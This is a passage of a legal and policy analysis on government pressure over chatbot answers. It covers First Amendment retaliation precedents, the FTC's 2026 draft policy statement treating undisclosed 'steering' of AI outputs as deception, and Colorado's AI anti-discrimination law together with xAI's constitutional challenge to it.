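Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not include using the threat of an investigation to change how products "speak about or rank President Trump". She and Douek relied on *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court sided with the National Rifle Association against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group. Missouri had made a similar argument when it sued the Biden administration for pressuring social media companies to remove posts, and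 Bailey cited that lawsuit in his letter to Microsoft. The Supreme Court rejected the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had harmed them.

### Demands for records as retaliation for speech

The recipient of an investigative demand usually cannot challenge it until the agency asks a court to enforce it. But courts have increasingly let recipients sue earlier on the ground that the demand punishes them for protected speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Bailey had already lost one such case.

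In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported that X was placing companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. Musk, who owns X, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". On the day X sued, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation of the group under the state's deceptive practices act. He then demanded records on its funding, reporting and communications with advertisers. Bailey followed in 2024 with a demand that also sought personal information about donors in Missouri, according to The Daily Beast's *Judge Kills Missouri AG’s Elon Musk-Inspired War Against Media Matters*. Judge Amit Mehta blocked both investigations with preliminary injunctions. Mehta held that Bailey's public statements were "direct evidence of retaliatory intent", Media Matters reported.

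Paxton appealed and lost. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out what a recipient has to prove:

- The recipient engaged in speech or other conduct that the First Amendment protects.
- The official's response would deter a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking again.
- The official acted because of the speech.

Much of the evidence of Paxton's motive came from his own statements. He announced the investigation as a response to Media Matters' reporting, called the group "radical" and urged other attorneys general to investigate it too. On appeal, he did not dispute that the investigation was retaliatory. Media Matters documented the harm in sworn statements. Its editors had declined to publish two articles, a reporter had left relevant details out of others, and the group had paused similar work on at least one other platform.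 Staff had also avoided creating records that Texas might later obtain. The harm occurred even though Paxton had never gone to court to enforce the demand.

The court distinguished an earlier case that Twitter had lost. Paxton sent Twitter a similar demand after it banned Trump in 2021, and another appeals court found the company's account of how the demand chilled its speech too vague. Karen Henderson, one of the three judges in the Media Matters case, took a narrower view. According to Courthouse News, she did not think the chilling effect was enough but agreed that Paxton had damaged the group's professional relationships.

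The FTC sent Media Matters its own demand in May 2025, as part of an investigation into advertiser boycotts. Among other things, it sought every study the group had conducted or commissioned on social media advertising, with "all data sets and code" needed to reproduce the results, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025). A district judge blocked the demand in August, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October the appeals court voted two to one to keep the injunction in place while the FTC appealed. Judge Walker dissented, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

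The appeals court never ruled on the injunction. It heard argument on 13 April 2026, and a week later the FTC moved to drop its appeal because it had withdrawn the demand, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The court dismissed the appeal on 4 May. Media Matters (2026) announced a binding settlement that bars the FTC from issuing the same or a substantially similar demand, and said the agency had confirmed in writing that the group is not the target of any investigation.

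While that appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided a case with the political sides reversed. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious anti-abortion group, for its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. The state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had been misled into thinking that the centres provided abortions, according to *Supreme Court* (2026), a post on the law blog Religion Clause. On 29 April 2026 all nine justices held that the group could already sue in federal court because the subpoena had injured its First Amendment rights, even though no state court had yet ordered it to comply. The law firm King & Spalding called this a "potentially powerful tool" for recipients of government demands in its *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026). The justices decided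 only that the group could sue, so New Jersey could still defend the subpoena.

The decision soon helped an organisation on the other side of the culture wars, the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which publishes standards of care for transgender patients. In January 2026 the FTC had demanded the group's communications about its latest standards and the evidence behind its claims about treating minors. In May, Judge James Boasberg ruled for WPATH and cited *First Choice* on how demands for private member information discourage protected activity. WPATH's declarations described staff and members who feared that the FTC would distort their internal discussions.

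The ruling did not stop the FTC from suing. In June it sued WPATH in Fort Worth, Texas, alleging that the group had deceived doctors about its standards, according to Techdirt, a technology blog that condemned the suit as punishment for speech. An injunction against a demand for records can spare an organisation from having to find and disclose them, but the agency may still bring a deception case using whatever evidence it already has.

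These precedents would give an AI developer a partial defence against a letter like Bailey's. Evidence of motive would be easy to find, since Bailey announced the letters as resistance to "censorship targeted at our President". But a court may see little to block in a request for voluntary answers. The developer would also have to establish that the First Amendment protects its model's answers, and then prove harm in the detail that Twitter failed to supply. Engineers might have to swear that they had changed the chatbot's answers about Trump because they feared an investigation. A company that markets its chatbot as factually reliable would have good commercial reasons not to file such a statement.

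## The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal on steering AI answers

Bailey never quoted a promise of political neutrality from any of the companies he wrote to. A year later, the FTC proposed to treat the whole industry as having made a similar promise. In its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it argued that AI companies lead people to expect the best answer their systems can give, so a company that secretly designs its system to pursue some other goal is likely to be deceiving its customers. The FTC calls this "steering".

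A policy statement explains how an agency intends to enforce a law. It creates no new duties, and courts can interpret Section 5 differently from the agency, but companies study such statements to judge whom the agency may investigate.

### How the proposal came about

The proposal grew out of an effort to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and an attempt to add it to a defence spending bill also failed. President Trump then turned to an executive order, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) by Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC.

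Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, giving the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (section 7, as quoted by ICLE). He cited Colorado's anti-discrimination law as an example, saying it could "force AI models to produce false results". The FTC therefore had to base its preemption argument on deception, and Trump had already assumed that some state laws would be preempted.

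An earlier order, number 14319, had barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). That order covered only government purchases, while the FTC's proposal applies the same contrast between accuracy and ideology to products sold to the public.

The 90 days ended on 11 March 2026 without a statement. Some web pages, such as AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026), wrongly give that as the date of issue. Colorado was meanwhile replacing its law, and Moriarty writes that some observers assumed the FTC had quietly dropped the idea. The FTC (2026) announced the statement on 1 July as a draft for public comment. Both sitting commissioners voted for it. It appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 FR 41638), and the comment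 period closed on 31 July.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted, revised or used the statement since. Two issues of a law firm's newsletter, *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)* and *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, list selected FTC cases, and none involves steering. The one AI matter was an ordinary false advertising case about three companies that claimed their AI service targeted ads using conversations picked up by smart devices, when they were really reselling email lists. The FTC has also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, but it reportedly concerns the security of AI agents and the handling of consumer data, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

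### The argument in outline

The FTC's reasoning has four steps:

1. AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers, and they rarely check them.
3. A company that steers its system towards an objective that users neither set nor expect is likely to deceive them.
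4. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the objective prominently enough to change what consumers expect.

Some critics of the proposal think the FTC has identified a real problem. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, filed a long and mostly critical response, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026). But he agreed that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its makers designed it to pursue objectives materially different from those users expect. He also thought several parts of the draft were settled law: AI companies have no exemption from Section 5, good motives do not excuse deception, and fine print does not cure a misleading headline.

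The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people get more of their information through them (*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute credited the FTC with drawing attention to free speech problems in state AI laws but urged the agency to be restrained about its own powers.

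Reuters reported the announcement as a warning about chatbots whose responses reflect "ideological objectives" (Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). Moriarty reads the legal argument more narrowly, as applying deception law to claims about AI models and not to the models' output. On this view, a company may build a left-wing chatbot if it does not lead customers to expect something else. That is correct as far as it goes, but the FTC also thinks that practically every AI company has led customers to expect something else. The limit Moriarty describes therefore protects companies only if the FTC is wrong about what they led customers to expect.

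### The promise

The FTC quoted marketing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner", "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It also relied on what it called the "inherent value proposition" of AI systems as tools for solving human problems. From both, it inferred a promise of the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints".

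Sayyed considers much of this language puffery, since nobody can test whether a chatbot is like an expert in a pocket. He also objects that the FTC took different slogans from different companies and derived a single promise that binds the whole industry. When an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, he would require a survey or similar evidence for each company and each claim.

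ICLE bases its argument that disclaimers lower consumers' expectations on a survey of six providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Gab AI, xAI and Google). All six warn users about inaccurate output. Anthropic tells users not to rely on an answer without confirming it independently, and DeepSeek describes its answers as "for your reference only". None of the six claims perfect accuracy or complete ideological neutrality.

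The FTC has a good reply to ICLE. It accepts that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy", but the promise it alleges is about what the company is trying to do. A warning about mistakes doesn't address that promise, just as warning a patient that an operation may fail doesn't disclose that the hospital pays the surgeon a bonus for each one.

This reply does not answer Sayyed. A customer might take "thinking partner" as a promise about the developer's training objectives, or as a pleasant description of a product that helps with essays. The first step of the FTC's argument is a guess until it finds out how customers read the phrase, which it could do by commissioning a survey.

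Moriarty sees an older difficulty in cases where a company has said nothing relevant. The FTC can then complain only about the company's silence, and in *International Harvester* (1984) the agency refused to treat silence alone as deceptive. International Harvester's tractors could spurt hot fuel, and FTC staff argued that offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners rejected this argument because, as Moriarty quotes them, calling "pure omissions" deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits". They instead treated the company's failure to warn as an unfair practice, based on the injuries to consumers.

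The FTC would presumably answer that AI companies have said a great deal about their products. It could add that, under its 1983 statement, selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, and a chatbot's purpose is to answer questions. That argument would be persuasive against a developer who had corrupted a chatbot's answers on all topics, but less so if the chatbot is slanted on a few contested topics and reliable on everything else. Such a chatbot resembles a tractor that ploughs well but has one rare, undisclosed hazard.

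### What users expect, and the 90 percent figure

The FTC's main evidence about consumers is that they accept AI outputs without fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time. According to Sayyed, this figure comes from Ted Ladd's *Forbes* article of 5 March 2026, "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI. Let’s Fix That". The FTC therefore relied on a magazine's account of a finding by Anthropic, one of the companies whose marketing it criticises.

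The figure also seems to have changed meaning between the headline and the FTC's use of it. The headline refers to a share of users, while the FTC refers to a share of occasions. If every user checked one answer in three, nobody would count toward the headline's 91 percent, but users would still accept two thirds of answers unchecked.

Whichever version is right, the figure measures reliance. Sayyed points out that it does not measure what people believe about a developer's training objectives. Someone who expects a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone might still accept most of its answers without checking, as might someone who only wants a pasta recipe.

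The FTC accepts that AI systems "are likely to simultaneously pursue multiple objectives", and that this will often match what consumers expect. It is difficult to decide which undisclosed objectives do not. In a footnote, the agency concedes that the exact line between what is and isn't bias "may be difficult to draw". Sayyed replies that a policy statement meant to give companies certainty should not make liability depend on such a line.

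That criticism of the drafting is fair, but it does not defeat the theory, because many legal rules have clear cases on either side and uncertain ones in between. Most users would expect a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, and few would expect it to give a false date to suit its developer's politics. The 1983 statement lets the FTC presume some consumer beliefs without a survey, but the agency would need evidence for the uncertain cases, such as whether users expect a chatbot to avoid repeating an ethnic stereotype that has some statistical basis.

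The FTC must also prove that the promise is material. Sayyed objects that the agency presumes its inferred promise is material across the whole industry, although its 1983 statement calls for "special caution" with some implied claims. Under the same statement, the agency should look closely before it brings a case over a cheap, frequently bought product that customers can easily evaluate, because sellers who mislead already lose business to competitors. Many chatbots are cheap, and people often compare them.

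The FTC presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics are material, and it could reply that accuracy is central to a product that answers questions. Hidden steering is also hard for customers to evaluate. A user can notice bad code because it doesn't run, but may never notice that a fluent summary has left something out. Sayyed accepts that some outputs are harder to judge than others.

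### Historical injustices and the "worse output"

To illustrate steering, the FTC imagined a company that might be "tempted" to secretly train its model to distort the answer to a factual question, to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Sayyed traces the phrase "historical injustices" to a Fox News article of 22 April 2026. According to its headline, the architect of Anthropic's "moral compass" had suggested that AI overcorrection could address historical injustices. Sayyed describes the article as a secondary account of one employee's remarks. A remark about what overcorrection could do is not evidence that Anthropic trained a model to misstate facts.

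Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, complains that the agency "does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement.

The FTC does not have to show that a consumer was deceived, as Free Press (2026) acknowledges in its comment, and it can warn an industry before anyone is harmed. The lack of a real advertisement is a bigger problem, because the recent AI cases that Sayyed thinks the agency got right all began with one. In those cases, companies had claimed, for example, that a chatbot could replace a lawyer or that a scanner could detect weapons. Sayyed suggests that the FTC first use its power to order companies to provide information for a study of what they promise, what consumers expect and whether any of this steering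 happens.

A real episode from 2024 comes closer to what the FTC fears. Google had tuned its Gemini image generator to show a range of people, and it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google had pursued an objective that users did not ask for, and some of the output was historically false. Within weeks of launch, Google stopped the tool from generating images of people. ICLE cites the episode as proof that competition and public criticism correct such failures without the government. They did so in this case partly because anyone could see the mistake. A subtle omission from a written answer might go uncorrected for much longer.

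Whether the FTC's concern covers this example also depends on the meaning of "intentionally". The FTC is concerned with systems that a company designs "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". Google intended the diversity but says it did not intend the false history.

If every model is the product of steering, as ZwillGen argues, the FTC has no unsteered version to compare against when judging whether steering made a model's answers worse. The firm gives the example of a developer who trains a chatbot to stop flattering its users. The developer may have overridden what those users wanted or made the answers more accurate, and the FTC's test does not determine which.

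However, the FTC could compare a model with the same model minus the disputed instruction or training step, which requires neither an untouched model nor a theory of what one is. Developers run such comparisons when they decide whether to keep a change. Suppose a developer's own tests showed that a change made answers to questions about nineteenth-century employment less accurate, and the developer kept the change because it preferred the new answers. That would be good evidence of a worse output.

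The comparison works only where someone can score the answers. The FTC mentions relationships, personal development and spirituality among the uses of chatbots, but nobody can establish the most accurate advice about a marriage. Sayyed would therefore limit the theory to claims an investigator can verify, such as whether a system used the sources it named or followed a constraint its maker had announced.

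Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity", "ideological objectives" or "best output". The agency could cite its IntelliVision case, where Ferguson declined to define "bias" and held the company to every reasonable reading of its own advertisement. But IntelliVision had chosen the word "bias" itself, whereas in the 2026 proposal the FTC supplies the ambiguous promise that it proposes to hold companies to.

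The agency's treatment of bias testing has the same weakness. The agency warns that a developer might sacrifice accuracy to "so-called 'equity'". ZwillGen responds with the example of facial recognition, where early systems trained mostly on white men's faces became more accurate overall once developers corrected the imbalance. Both consumer groups and industry have made this point. Beaudet, writing for the trade association The Digital Chamber, says that these systems need fine-tuning to work equally well on black and white faces.

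The FTC's test could accommodate this, since a change that reduces errors does not produce a worse output. The effect on accuracy depends on the method used, as the earlier lending example shows. Raising Group B's approvals from 31 to 52 would add people who will not repay, which would make the lender's predictions worse. Collecting better data on Group B might improve them. Both projects could be called bias mitigation, so the FTC would have to measure how each affected accuracy before it could call either deceptive.

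### Hallucinations and refusals

The FTC exempts hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces because of the limits of the technology. A company can still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. Sayyed calls the distinction sensible and wants the agency to expand it.

Some errors clearly belong in this category because nobody designed them. ZwillGen cites research in which a model could name Tom Cruise's mother but often failed when asked who her son was, because models learn associations in one direction. But ZwillGen also points out that hallucination rates depend on design. A developer has to choose how high a model's confidence must be for it to produce an answer instead of "I don't know." A low threshold produces more answers, including more false ones.

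The FTC can distinguish that choice from steering because a developer who sets the threshold is still trying to serve the user. This distinction is compatible with the rule that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception. If a company promises to aim for the best answer, its aim is part of the promise, so evidence that it aimed at something else is evidence that the promise was false. The company's reasons for choosing the other aim are irrelevant, even if they were noble.

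The distinction makes the FTC's theory less useful to people who think chatbots lean left. If a model acquires its slant by accident, as Llama 3 did on immigration in the experiment described earlier, nobody has steered it. The theory would not cover that slant, even if users found it just as objectionable, unless the company had also falsely claimed the model was neutral.

The agency also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed considers these exemptions reasonable as policy but finds no basis for them in deception law. A user who runs into an undisclosed safety rule doesn't get what she asked for, just like a user whose answer a developer has altered for the sake of equity.

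A better justification than the FTC's is that a refusal is usually visible. A user who sees that the chatbot has declined can go elsewhere, while a user who receives an altered answer has no reason to look further. That justification would cover open refusals for any purpose, including political ones, but not a chatbot that secretly gives a deliberately poor answer in the name of safety.

### Disclosure as a cure

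Deception depends on a mismatch between what a company leads people to expect and what it does, so the company can fix the problem by changing either one. The FTC accepts that a developer may pursue whatever objectives it likes if it tells users about them clearly enough.

The agency treats a disclaimer as clear enough only if it is as "persistent and prominent" as the claims it corrects and changes what people expect. A sentence "buried in terms of service" is not enough, and neither is a single notice that later marketing obscures. Sayyed considers this faithful to the 1983 statement. A published model specification would probably not meet the standard by itself, because few of a chatbot's users will have read it.

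Arnold & Porter lists practical questions that the FTC has left open. It is unclear whether a company could simply state that its outputs comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. The agency also has not explained how often a notice must appear, or who must give it when one company builds a product on another's model. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a developer's chatbot for its customers may not know every objective the developer trained into it.

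A developer that tried to disclose everything would also fail to inform people. Large developers train models towards many goals at once, and people would soon scroll past a list of them all above every answer. The FTC could reasonably reply that it only wants developers to disclose the objectives that would surprise people. But to identify those objectives, developers would need the same missing evidence about what people expect.

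Disclosure also weakens the argument that Trump asked the FTC to make. If a company can follow a state law and tell its users so, it can obey both that law and Section 5, which makes preemption hard to justify.

### Why the FTC chose deception over unfairness

The agency took no position on whether steering is also unfair. Executive Order 14365 had called for an explanation of how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). But the order's instruction on preemption mentions only deception, and an unfairness case would be much harder to win.

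The FTC would have to identify a substantial injury, and Sayyed thinks that receiving an answer whose politics the user dislikes is closer to the emotional harms that the 1980 unfairness letter excludes. The agency would then have to weigh the injury against benefits such as safety and legal compliance, and explain why dissatisfied users could not switch to another chatbot. It might succeed on that last point, since people cannot avoid a slant they don't know about. ICLE adds that treating a false or slanted answer as the injury would amount to punishing speech.

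Ferguson's record supports the same conclusion. In his Rytr dissent, he insisted that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury, and Moriarty suspects that the FTC chose deception because Ferguson doubts injuries that nobody can measure. The FTC doesn't have to prove injury in a deception case, but it needs a promise, which is why so much of the argument rests on a few slogans.

### One instruction with three aims

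Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as "your research expert". A user asks what studies have found about whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Economists have published studies that found job losses and others that found little or no effect. Before the conversation starts, the company gives the model one of these instructions and does not tell users about it:

| Aim | Undisclosed instruction |
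|---|---|
| Progressive: build support for a higher minimum wage | Leave out studies that found job losses |
| Conservative: build opposition to a higher minimum wage | Leave out studies that found little or no job loss |
| Commercial: please a restaurant chain that pays the developer | Leave out studies that found little or no job loss |

With any of these instructions, the chatbot could produce an answer that is true in every sentence but still misleading, because the user asked what studies had found and received only the convenient findings. The company has broken a promise in all three cases if "your research expert" implies an honest attempt to summarise the research, but not if the phrase is puffery.

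The conservative and commercial instructions are identical, so users would receive the same answer under either. Since motive does not matter, the FTC could not lawfully treat one as deceptive and the other as acceptable. It might find the commercial case easier to prove, because there would be a contract and a payment, and the agency has long treated undisclosed payment for an endorsement as deceptive. Customers may also care more about a hidden sponsor than a hidden opinion, which would help the FTC prove materiality, but it would need evidence of that.

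The fix is also the same. A label above each answer reading "This assistant favours research that supports a higher minimum wage" would probably protect the progressive company, but a line in its terms of service would not.

Small changes to the example make the case much weaker. If the user asks whether Congress *should* raise the minimum wage, the chatbot's answer is an opinion, which the FTC generally leaves alone. If the company gives no instruction and the model omits studies because its training text omitted them, there is no steering. An instruction to give both camps equal space is also an undisclosed objective. It would make the summary worse if most of the research supported one side, although many customers would call it neutral.

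### What else the theory would reach

The FTC draws all its examples from one side of politics: "equity", historical injustices, the avoidance of disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". Sayyed argues that deception law cannot distinguish between undisclosed objectives by their politics, and that the agency must either apply its principle to all of them or produce evidence that consumers expect some and not others. Applied evenly, the theory would cover a chatbot that its owner had secretly tuned to favor the right, or a Chinese model trained to avoid subjects that embarrass China's government. The one-sidedness of the examples also creates a First Amendment problem.

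Of the slogans the FTC quotes, xAI's comes closest to a promise about a system's aims. The full slogan, which ICLE quotes, is "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and it reveals more about the company's objectives than another company's "thinking partner" does. ICLE still thinks a court might dismiss the phrase as puffery. If the court did not, an undisclosed instruction to protect the owner's political allies would be a more straightforward case than any of the FTC's own examples.

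Moriarty sees even wider uses for the FTC's 2026 reasoning. Consumers may reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's, to use their personal information only for the purpose they gave it for, to keep that information reasonably secure, and to rely on lawfully acquired training data. If expectations like these count as implied promises, a company that fails to meet them without a clear disclosure has deceived its customers. A later FTC with different politics could use the reasoning to enforce all of these expectations, though the White House had asked for a policy that would reduce regulation.

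Ferguson has not always been so willing to apply Section 5 to chatbots. He dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI to the Justice Department, calling the complaint's use of Section 5 "wrong as a matter of statutory interpretation" and contrary to the First Amendment. Neither agency has published the complaint, so his reasons may have been good. But state attorneys general have brought cases alleging that Snap called the same chatbot safe for children when it was not. Moriarty argues that if the federal complaint resembled those cases, it rested on a much more explicit promise than the one Ferguson now attributes to every AI company.

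## Colorado's anti-discrimination law and the federal case against it

When President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deception displaces state AI laws, he cited Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, as his example. Under Section 5, the FTC can act against a biased algorithm only if there is a misleading claim or a substantial injury. Colorado's legislators instead required AI companies to guard against discrimination whether or not they had promised anything.

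### What SB 24-205 required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. These were decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The act did not cover a chatbot's opinion of a president, but it could cover the same model if an employer used it to screen résumés.

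The act required developers and the businesses that used their systems ("deployers") to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, religion, disability or another protected characteristic. The list did not mention political opinion.

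Legislators included the word "impact", a contested choice that extended the act to disparate impact. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations", partly because, he said, discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". The word "unlawful" probably narrowed the definition, since it suggests that a gap between groups counted only if some anti-discrimination law already forbade it.

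Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024), using a system solely to test it for discrimination did not count as algorithmic discrimination. The law also exempted using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could therefore use software to find more women to invite to apply for engineering jobs, but the exemption did not obviously cover software that chose which applicants to hire.

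Developers also had to give deployers documentation of known risks and what they had done about them, publish a summary on their websites, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused or probably caused discrimination. Deployers had to run risk-management programmes, assess their systems' impact and notify the people affected.

A violation of SB 24-205 counted as an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection act. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty, and only the attorney general could sue. This made SB 24-205 a consumer protection law in form, but an unusual one. Its "consumers" included job applicants who had never bought anything from an AI company, and the attorney general did not have to prove that anyone had been misled or that the harm outweighed the benefits.

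### The 2026 replacement

SB 24-205 never took effect. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced it, said in August 2025 that it was "really problematic" and needed fixing. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the earlier law.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and no longer requires risk-management programmes or impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Companies that build or use such technology must still make disclosures and keep records. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask how to correct wrong data about them and, where reasonable, can have a person review the decision.

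Discrimination by AI remains illegal in Colorado. *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that developers and deployers may both be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws for a discriminatory decision that AI materially influenced. But an employer no longer breaks Colorado's AI law merely by failing to check its software for discrimination.

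A violation of the new law counts as a deceptive trade practice even if nobody was deceived. The attorney general still has exclusive power to enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if Weiser completes the necessary rules by then. His office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and accepted comments until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

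The FTC still named the old law in its July 2026 proposal on steering, about seven weeks after Colorado repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, five weeks before the repeal. xAI's 75-page *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six constitutional claims, which fall into four groups.

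xAI argued that Colorado would force it to give up its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice. It said that to reduce disparate impact, it would have to change Grok's training data, its fine-tuning or the limits on its answers, and that the First Amendment protects these choices because they are expressive. It made a separate First Amendment claim against the disclosure duties.

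In its complaint, xAI describes Grok in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says it wants Grok to give an "unbiased and objective answer", yet it attributes Grok's design to the company's "hierarchy of values" and "viewpoint-driven philosophy". xAI needs the second description to claim protection for its speech, but that description weakens the suggestion that Colorado would be adding values to a model that had none.

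Some of xAI's evidence about its rivals is also weak. A blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Grok answered "Drive" and the other three answered "Walk", which xAI took to imply "some form of eco-bias". The other three more likely failed to account for the car having to be at the pump.

xAI also predicted that users would receive only "sanitized versions" of Grok's output. The duty of care covered a system's "intended and contracted uses", however, and xAI's terms forbid customers of its consumer chatbot from using it for high-stakes automated decisions. Its terms for businesses contain no such express ban. The act would therefore have mattered most for products that companies use to make decisions about people, though xAI builds both kinds of product on the same model.

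xAI argued that the law was vague. It asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. It also objected that legislators had not defined "reasonable care" and had let Weiser both write the rules and enforce them. The question about history is fair, but the objection to "reasonable care" is weaker because courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases.

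The act protected Colorado residents wherever a decision about them was made. xAI gave the example of a health care company with no office in Colorado that uses Grok to make a medical decision about a Coloradan visiting its clinic in another state. Under the act's wording, xAI could be liable. The Supreme Court does not strike down a state law merely because it affects other states, but xAI argued that Colorado was directly regulating transactions elsewhere and that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded any local benefit.

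xAI argued that the diversity exemption violated equal protection because developers had to either keep a truth-seeking model and risk liability for any disparate impact, or build one "with the sole purpose of increasing diversity" and avoid that risk. This overstates the exemption, which covered only expanding a pool. But xAI had a point that the state treated some race-conscious uses of AI more leniently than others, and courts examine such distinctions very strictly.

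### The Justice Department's intervention

On 24 April, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. Weiser did not oppose the request, and the judge granted it the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government the right to join an equal protection case if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance.

The department made only the equal protection claim, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the Jenner & Block lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026). It argued first that Colorado authorised discrimination through the diversity exemption, and second that the state compelled it through liability for disparate impact. On the second point, the department reasoned that any system's results will include some disparities, so companies that fear liability will adjust their systems until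 the disparities disappear. As a result, the department wrote in its complaint, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*).

Companies could well respond that way, because equal results are easier to show an investigator than reasonable care. But the law required only reasonable care, which a company could have shown by testing its system and documenting why any remaining gap was justified. The pressure on companies would have depended on Weiser's rules, which he had not yet written.

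The Justice Department publicly presented the case as a dispute about truth. Brett Shumate, head of its Civil Division, said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias" (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, head of its Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

### Where the case stands

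No court has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement among xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser to put the case on hold. Under his order:

- Weiser may not investigate or sue over violations of SB 24-205, or of any law replacing it that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session, until the court has ruled on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. The protection covers violations up to 14 days after that ruling.
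- xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, and may need to amend its complaint.

SB 26-189 is such a replacement, so the order covers it too. Cooper and colleagues described the agreement as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order contains no such limit. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported a pause of the whole law.

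The docket, last updated on 16 November 2026, lists no request for an injunction. The only activity it shows since April is a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The new law could therefore take effect on 1 January while the only official who can enforce it is barred from doing so. The order does not affect Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws.

xAI will have less to attack when it returns to court, because Colorado has repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which most of the company's argument about ideology concerned. Its objections to compelled disclosure and to regulation beyond the state's borders may still apply.

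### Is the adjusted result false?

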